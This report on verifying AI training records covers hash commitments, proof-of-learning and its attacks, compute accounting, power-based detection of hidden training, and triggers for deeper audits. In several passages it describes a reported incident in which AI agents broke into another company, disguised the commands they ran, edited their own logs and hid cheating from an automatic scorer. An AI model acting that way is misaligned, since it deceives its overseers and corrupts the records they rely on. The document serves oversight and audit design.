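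Anthropic argues that keeping these figures secret protects its competitive advantage and intellectual property. This is a reasonable argument for withholding the number of parameters and tokens, because together they are part of the recipe for a model. The argument is weaker for total computation, because Stanford CRFM asks for only one significant figure, and many combinations of model size and data round to the same total. A developer could publish the total and let an auditor check the numbers behind it in private.

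Smaller and more open developers publish far more. Microsoft gives both the total and active parameters of MAI-Thinking-1. The K2 Team has released the logs of 58 training runs and 380 checkpoints, along with the training data and code. Even these records have gaps. The team couldn't say how long one reinforcement learning stage of its smallest model took, because it received that stage as a finished checkpoint with no logged duration.

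## How an auditor can check that records are complete and unaltered

Calculations from a training log are only as reliable as the log. Someone may have altered a record, for example by changing the date of a safety test, or removed one, such as the note of a restart after a worrying result. The developer may also have trained an entire model without giving the auditor any record of it. No technical method detects all three problems.

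| Method | Altered record | Missing record | Unrecorded run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment lodged during training | Yes, if the change came later | Yes, if the commitment covered the record | No |
| Re-running parts of the training | Often, even if the record was false from the start | Sometimes, because the checkpoints around a gap don't connect | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Yes, for the steps it covers | Yes, for the steps it covers | No |
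| Comparison with chip inventories, bills and power data | Only if the change affects the totals | Only if the gap is large | Yes, if the auditor knows about the chips |
| Staff interviews | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |

### Commitments, hash trees and append-only logs

A hash function turns a file into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, changing one character gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that matches. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, gives a 32-byte code whether the file is one line of a log or an enormous checkpoint. A developer that gives this code to an outsider has made a cryptographic commitment to the file without revealing its contents. If an entry is short and predictable, the outsider could guess it and check the guess against the code, so the developer should add a random number before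 hashing.

A training log may have millions of entries, so it's easier to combine their codes in a hash tree, or Merkle tree, and lodge only the final combined code. Suppose a log has four entries, with codes shortened to two characters for readability.

1. The developer hashes each entry. The loss at step 1,000 gives 4e, the loss at step 2,000 gives 91, an engineer's restart gives c7, and the next checkpoint gives 0b.
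2. It joins the codes in pairs and hashes each pair. 4e91 gives 5d, and c70b gives e2.
3. It joins those two codes and hashes them again. 5de2 gives 38, the root of the tree, which the developer sends to an outsider.

Months later, an auditor asks about the restart. The developer hands over that entry and the codes 0b and 5d. The auditor hashes the entry to get c7, combines it with 0b to get e2, and combines 5d with e2 to get 38, which matches the outsider's copy. If the developer had rewritten the entry to describe a routine checkpoint, the calculation would have produced a different final code. The other three entries remain secret. For a log of a million entries, the auditor would need only about 20 codes instead of two.

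In an append-only log, the developer computes each new code from the new entry and the previous code, so removing an old entry changes every code after it. If the developer sends its latest code to the outsider every hour, it can't delete the record of last week's restart without detection, and an hour without a code leaves a visible gap. Ninety days of hourly codes come to about 69 kilobytes, which is too little data to justify refusing.

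*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a proposal for valuing training data, includes a ledger of this kind. Its auditor checks that the list of training documents matches the committed list and that the chain of codes is intact. The auditor also checks that the chain starts from the expected initial parameters and ends at the claimed model, and that the recorded test results are consistent with the other entries.

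A commitment protects a record only from the moment the outsider receives it. A developer facing an inquiry in June could write a false log for March, build a valid hash tree from it in minutes, and hand over both. The tree would show only that nobody had changed the log since June. If the outsider has held the root since March, the developer would have had to falsify the log then, before it knew how the model would turn out or what anyone would ask. The outsider should also accept only one root for each run and period, because otherwise the developer could commit to both a truthful log and a sanitised one and decide later which to reveal.

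A commitment doesn't show that the original record was true. In the Hugging Face incident, AI agents falsified parts of their own transcripts, and hashing those transcripts would have preserved the false passages. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* acknowledges the same limit in its four checks, which don't establish that the developer carried out the training correctly. A code also can't restore a deleted file. If a developer deletes most of its checkpoints to save space, as the K2 Team did, the codes prove that the deleted checkpoints existed, but the auditor can't test them.

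### Re-running parts of the training

An auditor can test whether a training record is true by repeating part of the training. The auditor loads one checkpoint, trains it on the logged data with the logged settings, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the developer used data or settings other than those logged, the two should differ.

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a protocol for proving who trained a model. The real owner has the data order, settings and intermediate checkpoints, while a thief may have only the finished model. A verifier re-runs selected segments of the training and accepts the training history if each result falls within a set distance of the recorded checkpoint. The protocol aims to make faking a history take at least as much computation as the original training.

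Researchers soon found attacks on proof-of-learning. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes how a thief who can modify the training data can add carefully chosen noise to it, so that each training step moves the model towards the stolen weights. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, which shares an author with the original proof-of-learning paper, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) constructed training histories that contained invalid steps and still passed verification. They also studied valid histories that took less computation than real training.

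An AI developer is harder to guard against than a thief because it has the real data and checkpoints, and it might pay twice the cost of a run to hide a violation. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) protects a later version of the protocol against attackers who cheat to save money. That motive is a sensible assumption for a contractor paid to train a model, but a poor one for a developer trying to avoid a legal penalty.

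*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method, proof-of-training-data, that restricts which training histories a developer can claim. The developer hashes every item of data and combines the hashes with a random number to produce a seed, which determines both the model's initial parameters and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one document produces an entirely different order. If the developer later replaces a forbidden dataset with a permitted one in its records, the resulting order won't match its checkpoints.

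Choi and colleagues also found a way to test whether a checkpoint matches the reported training data. A language model does unusually well on text it has just trained on, and the effect fades as training continues. At each checkpoint, the auditor compares the model's loss on a sample of the data it supposedly just trained on with its loss on text held out of training. If the developer skipped the data or made up the checkpoint, the effect is missing or weaker. Testing 1% of the data takes about 1.3% of the original training compute. The researchers tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and on published models with up to 1 billion parameters.

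| Simulated deception | What revealed it |
|---|---|
| Joining the histories of two different runs | A sudden jump in the parameters, and no memory of earlier data |
| Inventing checkpoints between two real ones | No memory of the data the model supposedly just saw |
| Skipping some of the declared data | Weaker memory across the sample, even when only 5% was missing |
| Adding undeclared data to one segment | A larger change in the parameters, confirmed by re-running the segment |

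The memory test can't find undeclared data, because the auditor doesn't have that data to test. Re-running a segment of training can, but only if the auditor picks the right segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could escape detection by adding a modest amount of data to a few segments. It could also add some data and skip some of the declared data, which would hide the unusually large change in the parameters. Their method doesn't detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers and may take very little data to create.

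It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its training data during training, so nobody can fix the order beforehand. This gap is serious because the run OpenAI selected for METR to examine uses reinforcement learning. A developer could at least commit to each batch of rollouts and rewards when it produces the batch, so that it couldn't edit the batch afterwards.

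### How many segments to re-run

Suppose a run has 1,000 segments, and the records for 20 of them, or 2%, are false. A randomly chosen segment has a 98% chance of being honest, so the probability that 50 random segments include at least one false one is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Using 5% of the original compute gives the auditor a 64% chance of catching the developer. For the 25-million-chip-hour run described earlier, that is 1.25 million chip-hours, or $2.5 million at $2 each. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 150 segments and $7.5 million. A 64% chance may be enough to deter a developer that would lose its reputation or its licence to sell the model if caught.

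Random checks are much less likely to catch small deceptions. If only one of the 1,000 segments is false, 50 random segments have a 5% chance of including it, and 150 have a 15% chance. The auditor should therefore choose some segments at random and others because they look odd, such as those in which the parameters moved unusually far. If the auditor re-ran only the odd ones, a developer could hide its deception in segments that look ordinary. The auditor must also announce its choices only after the developer has committed to all the checkpoints.

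Re-running takes money and suitable chips, and it exposes the developer's data and model. Choi and colleagues suggest using a cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to outside networks. The auditor would receive only hashes in advance, and the developer would supply the matching files inside the cluster.

### When an honest re-run gives a different answer

Even an honest developer's checkpoints are hard to reproduce exactly. Computers round after each operation, so the order of a sum can affect the answer. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a 16-bit number format whose largest value is 65,504:

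(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

The second sum gives 0 because the format can't store −65,503 and rounds it to −65,504. Different chips add numbers in different orders. In another of their examples, the same short calculation gives 0 on Nvidia's L40S chip and 0.0020 on its A100.

These differences build up over a training run. An auditor can't compare a hash of its result with a hash of the developer's, because one different bit changes the whole hash. The auditor has to accept any result that is close enough, which leaves room for a developer to hide a small change.

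*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to make the results match exactly. The developer trains with more digits than the final model needs and rounds regularly. Where two chips might round in different directions, the developer records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. This method reproduced training exactly across three types of Nvidia chip, for an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million.

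Exact results also make disputes easier to settle. The auditor repeats the training and builds its own hash tree of checkpoints. If its root differs from the developer's, the two sides compare codes further down the tree until they find the last checkpoint on which they agree. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons. A judge then re-runs only the next segment to see who is right. Srivastava and colleagues treat a developer that won't reveal a code in time as having failed the audit. The main drawback is that the auditor has to repeat the whole run up to the disagreement, which is too expensive for the largest models.

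*Verde* (2025) instead uses a software library called RepOps, which makes every type of chip do its additions in the same order. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) used RepOps to train a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. They published a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can replay any of the roughly 81,000 steps on a single ordinary machine, even an Apple laptop, and get the same result down to the last bit. Replaying the entire run on one machine would take far too long, so they propose that many volunteers each check a few steps.

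This is the strongest check that anyone has demonstrated on a language model of this size, but training cost about five times as much as with ordinary optimised software. For the 25-million-chip-hour run, that would add 100 million chip-hours, or $200 million at $2 each. No leading developer is likely to agree to that. Hashing accounts for a much smaller part of the cost. It took about 6 seconds per step and reduced training speed by 22%, and Donaghy and colleagues expect to eliminate nearly all of this slowdown by hashing on the GPU. Hashing only the checkpoints that a developer already saves would cause almost no delay.

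Badash and colleagues worked out how Nvidia's matrix units order and round their calculations, then wrote a program that reproduces the results on an ordinary processor. It matched the GPU in every test, across three chip generations and three types of number format. The auditor only has to know which GPU the developer used. This method suits an audit better because the developer doesn't have to change its training software or slow anything down. However, the tests covered only matrix multiplication. To replay a large run exactly, an auditor would also have to reproduce the other operations and the order in which thousands of chips combined their results.

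For now, auditors of the largest runs will probably have to accept approximate matches. They can measure the normal variation by re-running an accurately recorded segment several times, and investigate any checkpoint that falls well outside it.

### Proofs that don't reveal the model

Zero-knowledge proofs could cover training steps as well as remote queries. That would remove much of the secrecy problem, but existing systems are far too slow for large runs. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), zkDL can prove one training update in less than a second, but for a network with only 10 million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that another system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes per update for an image model.

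*VeriLoRA* (2025) handles models with up to 13 billion parameters by proving a type of fine-tuning that leaves most of the model unchanged. For the slowest model, each training step on a single example took 249 seconds to prove, plus 554 seconds for the commitments. At that rate, 1,000 examples would take more than nine days, and pretraining uses trillions of tokens. Checking a proof took less than four seconds, so the developer would bear nearly all of the burden.

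Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving how the finished model performs instead. The developer commits to a checkpoint, the auditor then chooses test text, and the developer proves how the checkpoint scores on it. Because the commitment comes first, the developer can't adjust the model to suit the test. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, and checking the proof took less than half a second. An auditor could use this method to verify a claimed safety score, but not to learn which data went into the model or whether an engineer intervened.

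Rounding is a difficulty here too. Most proof systems use exact arithmetic, so they prove a rounded version of the calculation, which differs slightly from the one the chips did. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof in which both sides calculate approximately. The auditor accepts any answer within a small error and, with high probability, rejects any answer beyond a larger one. The result is theoretical, and the paper doesn't apply it to a training run. Until such proofs take much less computation, re-running a sample of segments is the more realistic way to check a large run.

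### Finding runs that nobody recorded

An auditor could verify every record it receives and still miss a run that the developer never mentioned. To rule out such a run, the auditor has to start from the chips instead of the records. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes this principle as compute accounting, in which a developer that says it has trained nothing above a certain size must account for all the work its data centres could have done.

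For example, a developer with 50,000 chips has 438 million chip-hours available in a year. If its scheduler logs account for 400 million and chip telemetry shows 20 million idle, 18 million are unaccounted for. That is 4% of the total, but if the chips are H100s running at 40% utilisation, about 7 million chip-hours are enough to exceed the EU threshold. An auditor therefore can't dismiss a gap just because it is a small percentage of the total.

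The chip count should come from someone other than the developer. Chip sellers have invoices and serial numbers, cloud providers have bills, and data centre landlords know how much space and electricity they supply. The auditor can compare these with the developer's inventory and visit a data centre to check serial numbers on a random sample of machines. The sources are not always fully independent, since some cloud providers own shares in developers, but falsifying several companies' records consistently would still be much harder than falsifying one company's.

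Electricity use can also show what kind of work the chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, so the power draw of the whole data centre rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. The detector needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second. An auditor could clamp one onto an input cable instead of relying on the developer's sensors.

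When the developer did not try to hide training, the detector found at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways to hide the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded, and it concealed up to 73% of the five-minute samples. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale training, this method required 93 to 267% more compute to reach the same loss.

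These results are encouraging, but the power data came from a simulation. Other workloads with a similar power pattern also trigger the detector. Reinforcement learning may be harder to detect because the chips spend much of their time generating text.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a monitor that learns from reference data what the declared jobs look like and flags anything else. If even a small amount of hidden training gets into the reference data, the monitor treats that training as normal and misses it, without producing any false alarms that would warn the auditor. Auditors therefore shouldn't let a developer collect the reference data unsupervised.

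*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes network devices that record random samples of the traffic between servers, so that a verifier could compare them with the declared work. It also suggests checking that declared data fills most of a cluster's memory, which would leave little room for a hidden model.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes using the chips themselves to record training. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would copy the part of the model in the chip's memory, compute a hash of the copy, and store the hash where the developer couldn't change it. The developer would have to keep a training history that accounts for every hash, and inspectors would verify that history with methods like proof-of-learning. A secret training run would leave hashes that don't match any declared history.

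Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. A run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly above the American thresholds, would occupy about 4,000 H100 chips for a year at full speed. If the developer owned 100,000 chips, inspecting 60 chosen at random each year would give a 90% chance of finding evidence of the run. This assumes that each chip stores a code about once every ten days. The number of inspections rises to 24,300 for a run the size of GPT-3's, which used about 1/400 as much computation.

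An auditor and a developer can't set this up by contract alone, because chipmakers would have to build the firmware and governments would have to keep a directory of who owns each chip. Shavit also notes that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and that some chips would need exemptions because they are used for other scientific work. A developer could secretly train models on the exempt chips.

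A developer could also use chips that the auditor doesn't know about, by buying them through a subsidiary, renting them under another company's name, or borrowing a partner's cluster abroad. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to their owners, but it looked only for large facilities and located only 15% of the total. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

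Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would pass the EU threshold in about 29 days and the American ones in about 290 days. A model that triggers legal duties could therefore be trained in a data centre that is hard to spot from space. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the amount of computing power that matters gets smaller, finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail.

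A private auditor can't search the world for data centres, but it can require the developer to declare every chip that the developer or its affiliates own, rent or borrow. If the auditor later finds an invoice for undeclared chips, it has evidence that the declaration was false without having to prove what the chips were used for.

Interviewing staff is the other way to learn about an undeclared cluster, because somebody has to order the chips, pay the bills and fix the machines. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should be able to interview staff. Employees may keep quiet about a secret project out of loyalty or fear of losing their jobs, and in a large company most of them won't know about it. The auditor should therefore choose whom to interview, and include people in purchasing, finance and data centre operations as well as researchers. It could ask each person separately which computing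 jobs used the most chips in a given month, then compare the answers with the scheduler log.

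## What should trigger access beyond a routine audit

A routine audit can turn up something that its records don't explain, such as a missing block of chip-hours or a checkpoint that a re-run fails to reproduce. The auditor then needs a for-cause audit, and the contract has to state how strong the grounds for one must be. If the bar is too low, the auditor can use any oddity in a log to get into the developer's most sensitive files, but if it is too high, the auditor will have to prove a breach before seeing the records that could prove it. Ordinary contracts mostly require suspicion or "reasonable grounds" and leave the parties to argue about what that means. American courts have more experience setting such a bar, because police face a similar problem every day.

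### Between a hunch and probable cause

In 1963 a Cleveland detective, Martin McFadden, watched two men take turns walking past a shop and looking in the window, about a dozen times in all. He suspected they were planning a robbery. He stopped them and a third man they had spoken to, patted down the outside of their clothes, and found pistols on two of them, including John Terry. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold Terry's conviction for carrying a concealed weapon.

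The Court ruled that an officer must be able to point to "specific and articulable facts" that, together with reasonable inferences from them, justify the search. Later courts called this standard reasonable suspicion. It requires more than a hunch but less than probable cause, the standard for an arrest or a search warrant. Probable cause requires enough facts for a reasonable person to believe that someone has committed a crime or that a place contains evidence of one.

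In Terry v. Ohio, each walk past the store window was innocent on its own, but the repetition gave Officer McFadden grounds for suspicion. Signs in a training log often add up in the same way. A restart, a job with a vague name and a missing note are all ordinary, but an auditor who finds all three in the week after a bad safety test has specific grounds to put in writing.

The Court also limited the search to what the facts justified. McFadden could feel for weapons through the men's clothing because he had reason to think they were armed, but he couldn't search for other evidence. An auditor with modest grounds for further access should likewise get only a small set of records.

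Justice William Douglas, the lone dissenter, objected that the ruling gave the police more power than a judge, who could not have authorised the search without probable cause. Developers could make a similar complaint about an auditor that decides whether its own suspicions justify further access. The complaint is weaker when the developer has agreed to the standard in a contract, but it is still a good reason to involve someone else in the decision.

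### A sworn belief, or a vote to stop

The *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill before the US Congress, would set a much lower bar for access to one kind of training record. It would let copyright owners find out whether a developer had trained a generative model on their work. Four senators introduced the bill in July 2025, and Mondaq reports that two House members introduced their own version in January 2026.

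The owner would only have to swear in a declaration to a "subjective good faith belief" that the developer had used the work, so a sincere belief would be enough even if the reasons for it were poor. If the paperwork was in order, a court clerk would have to issue a subpoena for copies of the material or for records that identify it with certainty, without a judge first weighing the evidence. Senator Welch's office (2025) describes the process as modelled on the one for internet piracy.

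The bill offsets this low bar by limiting the subpoena. Owners could ask only about their own works, would have to keep the answer confidential, and could face court sanctions for a request in bad faith. An audit of a training run is harder to limit, because the auditor often can't tell which part of the log matters until it has read the rest. A sincere belief is therefore too weak a reason to give an auditor access to a whole log.

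The bill's penalty for refusal would suit audits better. If a developer ignored the subpoena, a court would presume that the developer had copied the work unless it showed otherwise. An audit contract could likewise let the auditor treat missing hours as undeclared training if a developer won't open the scheduler entries for a gap in its compute records, until the developer proves otherwise.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* puts the burden on whoever wants to stop an inspection. Any member state can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. The requesting state must supply the information behind its concern, but does not have to convince anyone with it. The Executive Council, a body of 41 member governments, has 12 hours to block the inspection. Blocking it requires a three-quarters majority of all the Council's members, and is allowed only if the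 request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the requesting state nor the accused state takes part in that decision. The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive.

The treaty also protects the accused state, which can shield sensitive installations and data unrelated to chemical weapons and propose alternatives to full access. The inspectors' report must assess how well that state cooperated. Afterwards, the Council reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and, if so, whether it should bear some of the cost.

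The right to request a challenge inspection is about as strong as inspection rights get on paper, but governments have been reluctant to use it. By the time *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) appeared, researchers had documented at least 336 chemical attacks in the Syrian civil war, and no state had requested a challenge inspection there. A state that requests one makes a public accusation and faces the diplomatic consequences. An auditor that hopes to keep its client has a similar reason to avoid accusing it. Automatic triggers, such as a gap that exceeds an agreed number, would help because the auditor wouldn't have to make an accusation.

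### Six triggers for an AI developer

Each trigger below rests on facts that an auditor could write down and a developer could dispute. Where the last column has two stages, the auditor gets the second set of records only if the first doesn't settle the matter.

| Trigger | Evidence the auditor needs | Records it should open |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained compute gap | More than an agreed number of chip-hours missing, with no adequate explanation after ten days | Scheduler entries, chip telemetry and bills for the period, then the configuration files and final checkpoints of the largest jobs |
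| Failed integrity check | A record that doesn't match its cryptographic commitment, or a re-run outside the normal variation, confirmed by a second attempt | Original files, backups, storage access logs and the neighbouring segments of the run |
| Serious incident | A reliable account of an AI system entering other systems without permission, evading monitoring or altering records | Transcripts and monitoring alerts from the incident, then rollouts and rewards from training |
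| Documented whistleblower report | A first-hand account with a document, or a detail of the alleged breach that the auditor can check | The records the report identifies, and interviews with staff who worked on them |
| Public claim contradicted by a test | A repeatable result that conflicts with a specific factual claim | The evaluation results, test settings and approvals behind the claim |
| Deletion of records the developer had to keep | An item on the agreed retention list with no matching file | Deletion logs, backups, any instruction to delete, and other records of the same run |

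The limit for a compute gap should be a number of chip-hours instead of a percentage, because a small share of a large developer's total can hide a run above the EU threshold. A limit of 1.5 million chip-hours would be well below the 7 million or so that such a run needs. The ten-day deadline for an explanation comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives a state that long to answer another's request for clarification. Developers will probably resolve most gaps at this stage by providing a list of failed runs.

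A mismatched hash is strong evidence that a file changed, but it doesn't show who changed it. In the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood found that OpenAI's agents had worked out how to run one command while the transcript displayed another. Agents also edited some logs of their own actions, although these turned out not to be the source of the transcripts. An auditor therefore shouldn't have to show that anyone at the company tampered with a record to get further access. If a model altered the logs, its developer needs the investigation as much as the public does.

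Tips are harder to judge. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop was carrying a gun. The police found him there with a gun, but the Supreme Court threw out the evidence. As PolicyRisk summarises the rule, an anonymous tip can't establish reasonable suspicion without independent corroboration. The caller had described the shirt correctly, but anyone at the bus stop could see it, so the description didn't show that the caller knew of a crime. Similarly, an informant who correctly names a developer's cluster has shown only that they know the cluster exists. A tip that gives a restart time the auditor can look up is much better evidence.

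A quotation from an unnamed employee usually wouldn't justify access beyond a routine audit. In a September letter to OpenAI, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited a staff member who had told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. The remark includes no date, model or run, so it would justify asking for a list of earlier incidents, as Blumenthal did, but not opening a training log. An employee with more to report should face the same standard for triggering an audit as for legal protection. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 describes protection for staff with "reasonable cause to believe" that their information reveals a critical risk or a false statement about one, and an audit clause could use the same words.

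A test that contradicts a developer's factual claim is a stronger reason for further access than a disagreement over what the developer promised. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the framework required extra safeguards only if high cyber risk came together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous, and reading the training log wouldn't resolve that ambiguity. But OpenAI also said that the model hadn't shown long-range autonomy in its tests. If an outside tester saw the model work alone for days, that would contradict OpenAI's claim, and the auditor should see the test results OpenAI relied on.

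### Incidents that don't count until someone is hurt

The incident definition in SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers, would be a poor model for an audit clause. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Jonathan Snow, an official from that office, said at a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported.

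The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights (its parameters) that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, under certain conditions

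*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that three of these categories require actual harm. The laws in New York and Illinois define the term identically. Amendments to SB 53 narrowed some of the categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to a California State Assembly analysis. Under the final wording, if a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would have no duty to report it until somebody was injured.

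The deception category doesn't require an injury, but the model must have acted outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and its actions must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because the test was meant to measure hacking skill, not whether agents would deceive OpenAI. Their reading fits the wording better. They think the catastrophic-risk condition is the hardest to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

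In July, outsiders couldn't tell whether the agents had deceived anyone. In August, METR and Redwood reported that the agents had tried hard to hide their cheating from the automatic scorer but only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. The investigators had to read the transcripts to find that out. Arnold and Llerena object that the law is circular in this way, because a report is supposed to produce the same information that a developer may need to know whether it has to report.

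Access beyond a routine audit should depend on what the AI system did, such as entering a network without permission, and not on how much harm it caused. A trigger based on the amount of harm would have kept the training logs closed after hundreds of agents broke into another company.

There is a reasonable case for the narrower wording. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Reporting under SB 53 is also a much smaller burden than opening a training log, since a report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the model was in internal use. Arnold and Llerena would use broad categories for light reporting duties and save narrow ones for more onerous disclosures. METR's spring review of four developers documented 44 incidents in which agents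 deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and auditors would have had too much to review if each incident had given them access to a full training log. A broad trigger is therefore workable only if it gives auditors access to a small set of records first.

The EU's Code of Practice requires more detailed incident reports. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, signatories must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and include the chain of events and a root cause analysis. They must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A developer can hardly analyse the root cause of a model's behaviour without consulting its training records, so an auditor could reasonably ask for the records the developer used.

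### What METR would investigate

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that developers log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least closely reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the proposal, which METR posted on its *Updates* page.

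Investigators would establish which models took part in the behaviour, under what conditions and with what safeguards, and how the agents' reasoning changed. They would ask whether the agents tried to deceive people, colluded with each other, or would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address its cause.

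To answer these questions, METR wants to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. It also wants interviews with staff, and either complete transcripts or the agents' environments.

In a training audit, the most useful thing an investigator can request is permission to run classifiers over the training data. The investigator could instruct an AI model to read each rollout and answer a question, such as whether the agent tried to leave its test environment. Counting the positive answers by training step would show whether such attempts became more common. The classifier could run as a remote query, so that only the counts leave the developer's machines.

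For more thorough investigations, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. These tests give better evidence of a cause than a rising count does, but the retraining costs money. On a large run, investigators would probably have to use a smaller model or a short segment of the run.

METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner. Its other work supports that estimate. One METR employee and one from Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. For a report on the pace of Anthropic's research, METR analysed data that the company supplied over about 11 weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The Hugging Face investigation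 lasted six days and did not cover the causes in training, so it was closer to a narrow inquiry than a full one. An audit clause could allow two weeks for a narrow first inquiry and 12 for a full one, and pause the deadline whenever the developer is late with records.

### One warning sign or two

A made-up example helps in deciding how much a single warning sign should open. Suppose developers materially misreport 2% of their training runs. A certain warning sign appears in 80% of the misreported runs and 10% of the others. When an auditor sees the sign, the probability that the developer misreported the run is

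(0.02 × 0.8) ÷ (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 0.016 ÷ 0.114 ≈ 14%.

If the auditor sees two independent signs, each with the same rates, the probability is

(0.02 × 0.8²) ÷ (0.02 × 0.8² + 0.98 × 0.1²) = 0.0128 ÷ 0.0226 ≈ 57%.

Out of 1,000 runs, 20 would be misreported, and the choice between the two rules would work out roughly as follows.

| Signs needed to open the full log | Misreported runs opened | Misreported runs missed | Accurately reported runs opened |
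|---|---|---|---|
| One | 16 | 4 | 98 |
| Two | 13 | 7 | 10 |

Requiring two signs instead of one spares 88 honest runs from a full inspection but misses three more misreported ones. Graded access is meant to keep most of the benefits of both rules. One sign gives the auditor access to a limited set of records, which can provide the second sign. For example, a compute gap gives the auditor access to the scheduler entries, and the developer has to produce the checkpoint only if those entries show something like a nine-week job with no configuration file. A 14% chance of misreporting seems enough to justify a few days with a scheduler log, but probably not three months with the whole training log.

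But this arithmetic depends heavily on the signs being independent. In an honest run, a cluster failure can cause both a compute gap and a missing log. If half of the honest runs with the first sign also had the second, two signs would raise the probability to only 21%. An auditor should therefore look for a second sign from a different source, such as an interview or an electricity bill, and not count two effects of the same failure as separate signs.

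The 2% is also a guess. If developers misreported 10% of runs, one sign would raise the chance of misreporting to 47%. Nobody has audited enough training runs to know the true rate, so if a contract required, say, a 50% probability, the parties would just argue about the starting number. It is better to write the triggers as facts and use the arithmetic to decide roughly how much access each one should allow.

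Some signs deserve more weight than others. Suppose a mismatched hash appears in 10% of misreported runs but in only 0.1% of honest ones. A single mismatch would then indicate a 67% chance of misreporting, which is higher than the chance indicated by the two ordinary signs together. Auditors should therefore get immediate access to the second set of records when an integrity check fails.

Granting access in stages also warns the developer. A dishonest developer that has just handed over its scheduler entries knows what the auditor will want next and could destroy it. The first sign of a problem should therefore also trigger a preservation hold on everything that later stages might open. Storing the files for a few more weeks costs an honest developer very little.

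### Fishing, planted leaks and deliberate ignorance

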